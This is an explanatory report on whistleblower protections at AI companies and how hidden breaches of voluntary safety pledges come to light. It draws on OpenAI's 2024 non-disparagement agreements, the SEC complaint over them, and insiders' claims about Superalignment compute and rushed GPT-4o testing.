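# Whistleblower protections and the detection of broken AI safety pledges

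## Safety pledges, hidden breaches and what whistleblower law protects

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, monitor or withhold its models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made many of them since 2023, mostly about "frontier" models, the most capable models of the day. Much of the promised work happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. A whistleblower is a person inside or close to an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or dangers to someone able to act on the report. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed or proposed laws to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. How far those laws can help expose broken pledges depends partly on the pledges themselves and partly on general features of American employment law, since most of the leading developers are American.

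### What the companies have promised

In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would judge a model's risks intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Most large developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published document stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Each company writes its own framework and can usually revise it.

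The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

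The accord imposes no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that the measures may one day become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

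The accord had no dates until December 3, 2026, when the White House published a first set. By December 31, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

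### Visible and hidden breaches

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report with every new model, then releases a model without one. This is a visible breach, because people outside the company can notice that the report is missing. Now suppose the company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but managers skip the test in the rush before a launch. This is a hidden breach, because the model looks like any other release and there is no public trace of the broken pledge.

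Who can detect a breach depends on whether it is visible or hidden. Journalists, academics and competitors can detect a visible breach by comparing the promise with the result, without anyone risking a job. The evidence of a hidden breach is internal, such as a gap in a test schedule or a message telling a team to move on. It can be seen by the testers, their managers, perhaps a few contractors, and an outside evaluator if the company has given one access to the right files. Nearly all of them depend on the company for their income or their access.

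Publishing a report does not prove that a company kept its pledge, because a reassuring line about biological risk reads the same whether the testers spent a month on the question or an afternoon. Several of the accord's commitments combine something outsiders can check with something they can't. Anyone can check on New Year's Day whether a company has announced its roadmap, but only insiders, and possibly the auditor, will know whether its engineers follow the internal standards due a month later.

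Karl Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that under voluntary self-policing a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. The three are advocates, and their article attacks OpenAI in particular, but their general point also applies to companies acting in good faith. A company with honest managers still chooses what its auditor sees, and may not know that one team cut a corner.

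### How American whistleblower law works

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", meaning an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a statute, a contract or a court-made rule forbids the particular reason. Whistleblower law is a set of these prohibitions. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues that if employers could fire people for reporting crimes, fewer people would report them, and that the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with freedom of contract.

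A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids punishment. Retaliation is that punishment, which can be dismissal, demotion, a cut in hours, a threat, or blacklisting with other employers. Many federal complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces more than 20 whistleblower statutes. To uphold a complaint, its investigators must find that the employee made a protected disclosure or did something else the statute protects, that the employer knew or suspected this, and that the employer took action against the employee because of it. An employee who turns out to be wrong is generally still protected if the belief was reasonable and in good faith.

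The main dispute is usually over causation, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. Some statutes make causation easier for the employee to prove. Under the 2009 economic stimulus law, for example, a worker had only to show that the report was a contributing factor, and suspicious timing could be enough. The employer then had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Employees who win may get their jobs back, with lost pay and legal costs. The deadline for filing a claim ranges from 30 days under one federal statute to three years under another, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

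Whether a report is protected depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it, and statutes differ on all three. The table compares four statutes, drawing on LawAI, the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) and, for the law covering federal employees, *Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

| Statute | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
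|---|---|---|---|
| Federal antitrust law (2004 act, as amended) | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents | Antitrust violations and crimes connected with them | The federal government, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
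| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | Violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, a special counsel's office, managers and, for some information, the media |
| Asbestos School Hazard Detection and Control Act of 1980 | Employees of state and local school authorities | Any asbestos problem in school buildings | The public |

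No single federal whistleblower law covers private employees in general. Congress has legislated one industry or subject at a time, often after a scandal. Airline workers, for example, are protected when they report breaches of aviation safety rules, and food-plant workers when they report breaches of food safety rules. The Ombuds' guide notes that tech employees have no dedicated statute and must fit their complaint into a law written for something else. State law partly fills this gap. California's section 1102.5 matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, but it does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to probe models for dangerous behaviour.

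### The gap between a pledge and the law

In the earlier example, a company skipped a test for biological weapons that it had promised to run. If a tester in California reports this to the state attorney general and the company fires her, section 1102.5 protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law. Unless a statute required the test, the company broke only a promise, and even a true and important report about it is not protected.

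The central difficulty with using whistleblower law to detect broken pledges is that most statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary pledge is usually legal. LawAI gives a harder case, in which a company's own testing shows that a model can be made to give effective help with a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If the release was legal, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported this to the government either.

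Her lawyer could instead try the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the Department of Labor, it lets employees of certain publicly traded companies complain of retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud. The Act might apply if a company falsely told its shareholders that it had run a test. It applies more narrowly to private companies, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would delay selling shares to the public. A false statement to customers about testing might also count as illegal deception. Both arguments require a false statement, though, and a promise that the company sincerely made and later dropped may not be one. Courts also recognize a doctrine against dismissals that violate "public policy", but it varies by state, and LawAI warns that employees often cannot predict whether it will cover them, even with a lawyer's help.

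Lawmakers have two ways to close the gap. They can make the pledge legally binding, so that breaking it is a violation any employee may report. California's SB 53 does this for the largest developers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a company that departs from its own published framework violates state law. Or lawmakers can protect reports of danger as well as of illegality, as Congress did for federal civil servants in 1989. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend this protection to AI companies. In a post on the bill, LawAI judged its protection for reporting dangers that involve no violation to be its most important feature.

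Binding pledges and legal protection for reports of danger cannot replace each other. A binding pledge covers only what the company promised, and a company that knows it will be held to its promises has a reason to word them more vaguely. Protection for reports of danger covers hazards that no framework foresaw, but it works rather poorly when a company skips a test, because the test would have shown whether the model was dangerous. Without the test, the tester may know for certain that the company broke its promise but have little basis for saying that anyone is at risk.

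LawAI also makes a serious argument for keeping any new protection narrow. It points out that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee, and that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help people who want to use it. It proposes protecting reports made to a designated government office that can keep them secure. In the case of the skipped test, the public would lose little under this limit, as long as the office had the expertise and power to act on the report.

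### What keeps people quiet

Even a well-protected employee has usually signed an agreement that limits what they can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even using only public facts. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but employees have to decide whether to speak before they know how a judge would rule. A broad NDA can also silence people when the company never meant it to.

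Disclosing a company's trade secrets can also lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. A 2016 federal law grants immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the skipped test broke no law, the tester lacks protection against dismissal and may lack this immunity too.

Whistleblowers at AI companies also risk losing equity, which makes up much of their pay. Equity means shares or similar rights that an employee earns in portions over several years (vesting), and an employee who is dismissed normally loses the unvested portion. Some contracts also let the company cancel shares already earned or block their sale, and until 2024 OpenAI threatened departing staff with such losses to get them to sign non-disparagement terms. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026)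 cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. On those figures, an engineer who loses the job gives up roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year in equity. Existing statutes do not mention equity, but Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count it as lost pay.

Foreign staff, a large share of the AI workforce, risk more than lost income because their visas often depend on their employer. A dismissed researcher may have to leave the country before a retaliation claim makes progress. Safety researchers may also lack protection because their job is to find risks and tell managers about them, and in some states an employer can argue that doing one's job is not whistleblowing.

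### Reporting, warning and leaking

Public debate about AI insiders often confuses reporting a breach, warning of a risk and leaking, which the law treats very differently. A tester reports a breach when she tells the attorney general, or a superior with power to act, that the company promised a test and did not run it. An investigator can check this factual claim against the records. She warns of a risk when she says that the company is releasing models faster than it can understand them. This is a judgement about the future with which people can reasonably disagree, and it may involve no broken promise or confidential information. She leaks when she gives the internal test schedule to a newspaper without permission.

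Most statutes protect a report to the authorities if its subject qualifies. A warning is protected only under laws that cover danger, and only if it goes to a recipient the law names. Leaks get the least protection. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice allows public disclosure in an emergency, or when those responsible have persistently failed to act, but they advise American lawmakers against protecting it because it would be "unprecedented in the US". "Unprecedented" is too strong, as the asbestos statute in the table shows, and the Ombuds' guide records that some federal laws protect public disclosures. But these are exceptions, and no comparable federal statute covers AI.

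Authorised cooperation is hardest to tell from leaking when employees talk to outside evaluators, the independent organisations that a developer lets test its models or investigate its incidents. One person may describe a conversation as help with an inspection that the company invited, and another may describe it as giving away the company's secrets. In one such dispute, OpenAI says that three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, while the researchers say they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

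## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. It dropped most of this arrangement within a week of the first press report. That summer, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to punish OpenAI for contract terms that they said kept staff from talking to the government. Though none of these terms broke a safety pledge, they matter for detecting broken pledges because the people who signed them were often best placed to know whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

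### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity "units". Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled the units, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose every vested unit. Staff tended to assume that their vested units were theirs for good, as vested equity is at most companies.

A general release is normally a waiver in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue over past grievances. Employees who noticed the phrase in their equity terms could reasonably expect to sign something like that. The document OpenAI gave them when they left was much longer and restricted what they could say afterwards. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox article that first described the agreement, Piper (2024) reported that it forbade former staff to criticize the company for the rest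 of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. In exchange, OpenAI let employees keep the equity units they had already earned but offered no new money.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. The employee promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". The employee also accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than they owned.

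Employees had little time to take advice. The incorporation documents allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who asked for two more weeks, got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a commentary on the leaked papers, notes though that the company gave more time when people pressed for it. A lawyer who drafts such agreements told Mowshowitz that 21 days would have been ordinary and that seven was not acceptable.

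One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future "tender events", the occasional sales that the company organises for its shareholders. Because OpenAI was a private company, he could not sell his units on a stock exchange. Without access to the tender events, he would still own the units but have no practical way to turn them into money.

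The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. That provision affected even people who had no plans to leave, since an employee who angered managers by raising a safety concern could lose both the job and years of past pay.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, refusing the non-disparagement clause put about $2 million of his equity at stake. He estimated that this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

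If he had signed, he would have kept his units and could have sold them at the next tender offer. He could not have criticized OpenAI again, even by quoting its own press releases, or told anyone why he had gone quiet. If he refused, the company could cancel the units after 60 days. He refused, and believed at the time that he was giving up the money.

The refusal gave him less freedom to speak than what he gave up would suggest. He had accepted ordinary confidentiality obligations when he joined, and these continued after he left. He could say that he distrusted the company's leadership but could not disclose the internal facts behind his distrust. Similarly, a tester who knew that OpenAI had skipped a promised safety test could refuse the exit papers and keep the right to call the company careless, but she would still break her contract if she told a newspaper which test it had skipped.

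Kokotajlo kept his equity because OpenAI dropped the threat once it became public. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is probably too strong, because the LessWrong post names three other former employees who are free of the agreement, either because they declined it or because OpenAI never offered it to them. But Kokotajlo said publicly what he had refused to sign, and Piper's reporting followed.

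### How the terms became public and what OpenAI withdrew

Piper's article appeared on May 17, 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems resigned. Outsiders were speculating about the reasons, and almost no former employee would talk. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign an exit agreement. Her sources said this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

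Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it. He wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it dated from 2019.

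On May 22 Vox published leaked company documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose the units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the agreement itself. The incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, contained powers to cancel equity and block its sale, and all three signatures on them were Altman's. When Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not directly answer.

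A chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause, but it is hard to blame an overzealous personnel department, because the power to cancel equity came from the documents that governed everyone's units. Mowshowitz goes further and finds the claim of ignorance implausible, since lawyers don't normally add such an unusual term unasked. He also points out that OpenAI was still issuing papers with the old language on April 29, 2024. By Kwon's account, his team had noticed the problem around then or slightly before.

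OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

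The letter did not mention tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox only that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. As Mowshowitz observes, the spokesperson did not promise access regardless of what a person had signed or said. He also found that OpenAI claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero.

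The legal effect of the release was uncertain too. Recipients compared their emails under the LessWrong post and found that the wording varied. Some emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Others released people from particular clauses, but apparently not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. One former employee noticed that he could not announce his release without revealing what he had been released from, and wrote to the personnel department for permission. Another pointed out that the agreement's own terms allowed changes only through a document that both sides had signed.

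### How much the agreements concealed

The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release by the time it was published. The estimate is rough. It was drawn from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people the post initially named replied that they had never signed. Some people on the list had since joined government AI safety institutes or outside evaluators, where their work could include judging OpenAI's models. Observers might have taken their silence for approval.

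A commenter on the post doubted that the agreements had influenced such people much, because officials and evaluators usually avoid criticizing individual companies anyway, so as not to look partisan. A former employee who had signed, and who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave a similar account. This person had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and did not recall ever weighing the financial penalty. According to this person, researchers kept quiet because of ordinary confidentiality and the companies' informal power to cut off a critic's research collaborations or make life harder for friends still on the staff.

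That is one person's testimony, but it fits how the clauses worked. A non-disparagement clause mainly suppresses criticism based on public facts, which people outside the company can also make. The facts that would expose a hidden breach were already confidential under terms that employees accepted on joining and that OpenAI kept in May 2024. Ending the exit agreements therefore did little to help the public learn about breaches such as a skipped test. The threat to equity may have had a wider effect than the text required, though. A person with 2 million dollars at risk has reason to avoid journalists and regulators altogether, even on subjects where the law would have protected them.

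Other companies restricted their staff in milder ways. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and some agreements were unclear about whether the signer could reveal that the terms existed. In the summer of 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reports that the lawyer Chris Baker won a 27 million dollar settlement for Google employees who said that the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. OpenAI's terms were exceptional mainly because of the threat to vested pay, which a California employment lawyer described to Vox as "egregious and unusual".

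### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about OpenAI with the SEC through Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm specialising in whistleblower cases. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, described them only as current or former employees. On July 1 the firm wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, urging him to investigate, and Congress received a copy of the letter. The Washington Post obtained it from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and published the story on July 13.

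The letter concerned a wider set of contracts than the exit papers, including employment and severance agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
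- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement did the most direct harm to anyone who wanted to report a broken pledge. An employee who must ask permission before going to the government has to identify herself to the people she wants to report and tell them roughly what she knows. The waiver of awards did less obvious harm. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, a whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. For someone who stands to lose a lot of equity, an award may be the only realistic compensation.

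The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell all past and current employees about its violations and their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement. They also wanted the SEC to order OpenAI to correct what they called its culture of secrecy. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) also called for a broader investigation, into any underlying misconduct that the agreements might have frightened employees out of disclosing.

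OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The statement quoted in the Post did not address the consent requirement or the waiver of awards. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the disputed agreements were still in effect. Outsiders cannot check the allegations directly because the complaint and the contracts attached to it are confidential. Vox's documents confirm the exit terms, but the public evidence for the consent requirement is mainly the word of the whistleblowers' lawyers.

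### Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied chiefly on an SEC rule from 2011. Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede" people who want to contact SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. Using a confidentiality agreement to silence them, or threatening to use one, breaks the rule (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule also applies to privately held companies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), so it covered OpenAI even though its shares weren't publicly traded.

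The SEC can win such a case on the wording of a contract alone. Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*, a law firm's commentary, says the rule does not require intent to impede. In the first case, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that employees could read as a ban on contacting the agency. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) notes that the SEC identified no employee whom KBR had deterred. KBR agreed to rewrite the statement and paid 130,000 dollars. OpenAI's critics saw the case as a useful precedent, because the SEC had punished KBR even though the company agreed to correct its contracts. By the same logic, OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not have ended its liability for the earlier terms.

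Penalties have varied widely. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid 18 million dollars, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon, for asking hundreds of clients to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid 148,000 dollars. *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, reports that about 148 departing employees had signed the company's agreements to receive severance pay. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) puts this at 1,000 dollars per contract and calls it a significant decrease from many earlier penalties.

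The Foot Locker case is the closer parallel, because those agreements also made employees give up whistleblower awards. At the same penalty per agreement, 500 improper agreements would cost a company about 500,000 dollars, a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. Even a penalty like J.P. Morgan's 18 million dollars would have been trivial for OpenAI, which investors valued at about 80 billion dollars in 2024. Such a penalty is unlikely to deter a large AI developer, although the publicity and the duty to notify staff might.

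Some lawyers think the SEC has stretched its powers. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad". KBR, J.P. Morgan and Foot Locker all settled, so no court ruled on the objection in their cases.

### What the complaint could reach

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract that requires consent before an employee speaks to any federal authority also blocks reports about dangerous models to other agencies, but the SEC cannot use the rule to punish a company for that. A settlement can go a little further. KBR had to tell its employees that they needed no permission to contact any government agency, including the Justice Department, about possible violations of federal law. A similar notice at OpenAI would have helped many potential whistleblowers, but it would not have covered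 a tester whose company had skipped a voluntary test, because the company had broken no law.

As with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a safety lapse counts only if the company misled investors about it, and the false or misleading statement must generally be one that a reasonable investor would consider important. If OpenAI had wrongly assured investors that it had run a promised test, an employee's case would be stronger if the lapse exposed the company to lawsuits or threatened a major contract, and weaker if investors mostly cared about releasing the product quickly. A promise in a blog post that no investor relied on would be even harder to bring within the SEC's remit.

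Frances Haugen, who left Facebook with thousands of internal documents, had earlier filed SEC complaints arguing that the company had misled investors about harms on its platforms. Her case shows that a complaint to a financial regulator can draw public attention to matters well outside finance. The OpenAI complaint was different because it concerned the contracts themselves. Even if the SEC had accepted every allegation, it would have found OpenAI's agreements illegal without learning whether the company had broken any safety promise. Only Kohn's request for an inquiry into underlying misconduct could have led the SEC to examine that question, and only as far as securities law allowed.

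The lawyers argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told federal agencies to address the technology's risks, required the SEC to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that argument is no longer available.

### Senator Grassley's letter and the silence at the SEC

Congress could look beyond securities law. On August 1, 2024, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa who has worked on whistleblower protection for decades, wrote to Altman with three requests, due by August 15. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and for copies of the new versions. He wanted to know how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, what they wanted to disclose, and whether the company had allowed it. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that period and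 how each had ended.

The question about employees' requests was the best of the three, because if OpenAI had made staff seek consent, its files might show who had tried to report something and what had happened next. An answer of "none" would have been hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody had a concern or that nobody dared to ask. Grassley also could not compel OpenAI to answer his letter, because Democrats controlled the committee on which he was the senior Republican.

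Democrats were asking similar questions. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators had asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) requested information about the company's protections for whistleblowers. By then OpenAI staff had also joined an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. Grassley's office later cited his letter as background to the federal AI whistleblower bill he introduced in 2025.

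The SEC has disclosed much less. Kohn said in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. No charge or settlement appears to have followed. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, describes the Foot Locker order as the first action under Rule 21F-17 since Paul Atkins became SEC chairman, which rules out such a case against OpenAI between his arrival in April 2025 and May 2026. The SEC's confidentiality protects whistleblowers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the agency looked into the contracts and closed the matter or never started.

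The Foot Locker order, one small penalty in about a year, is thin evidence that the SEC still gives priority to protecting whistleblowers, though Troutman Pepper Locke reads it that way. The awards programme suggests the opposite. Jacobin, a left-wing magazine hostile to the administration, reports in *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC paid no whistleblower awards in the first three months of its 2026 fiscal year, after denying a record number of claims. Atkins has said that the programme creates "perverse incentives". An OpenAI employee considering going to the SEC today would probably no longer face the 2024 exit terms, but she would have less reason to expect the agency to act on her report or reward her for it.

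## Three promises that insiders said were broken

While the whistleblowers' lawyers were asking the SEC to examine OpenAI's contracts, other insiders were telling journalists that specific safety promises had been broken. In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given one of its safety teams the computing power it had publicly pledged. In June The New York Times reported a claim that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without safety approval, and in July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed testing of a new model. If these were breaches, they were hidden from the public. The companies' responses ranged from silence to a denial that Microsoft later withdrew.

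### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution and promised that, over the following four years, it would devote to the problem 20 percent of the compute it had already secured. Compute is the capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and a company's research and product teams compete for it.

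According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a recently fired member of the team, said on a podcast in 2024 that the pledge had been a key part of recruiting many people and that OpenAI broke it.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, citing six people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered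 the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, were also involved. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike confirmed part of this under his own name. In his resignation posts, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", though he did not quantify the shortage. He ended by urging those still at OpenAI to change its culture, as Goldman (2024) reported. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

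Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20 percent was to be allocated, which one source told Kahn nobody ever explained to the team. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. If it meant 5 percent a year, OpenAI should have provided a little over 4 percent by the time Kahn's article appeared. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, it should have provided almost nothing yet. The sources agreed that the team never got near 20 percent, but this proves a breach only on the first reading. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI closed the team with more than three years of the promise left, though the company could have argued that it was using the compute for similar research elsewhere.

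OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories for controlling future ones. More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight of them in August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

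Kahn's six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. His article came out on May 21, two days before OpenAI wrote to former staff promising not to take away their equity.

### A week to test GPT-4o

When Altman and Brockman promised "rigorous testing", OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, after safety tests that some of its staff thought far too hurried. The company had made two relevant promises. The first was the White House commitments of July 2023, in which companies agreed to publish the results of their safety evaluations and of adversarial tests, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That reporting clause set no minimum time for testing. The second was OpenAI's "preparedness" framework for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars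 in damage or kill or severely harm many people. If the risks looked high enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates.

GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three, all of whom asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, before the launch, spoke under his own name. On a podcast, he described a pattern of "rushed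 and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

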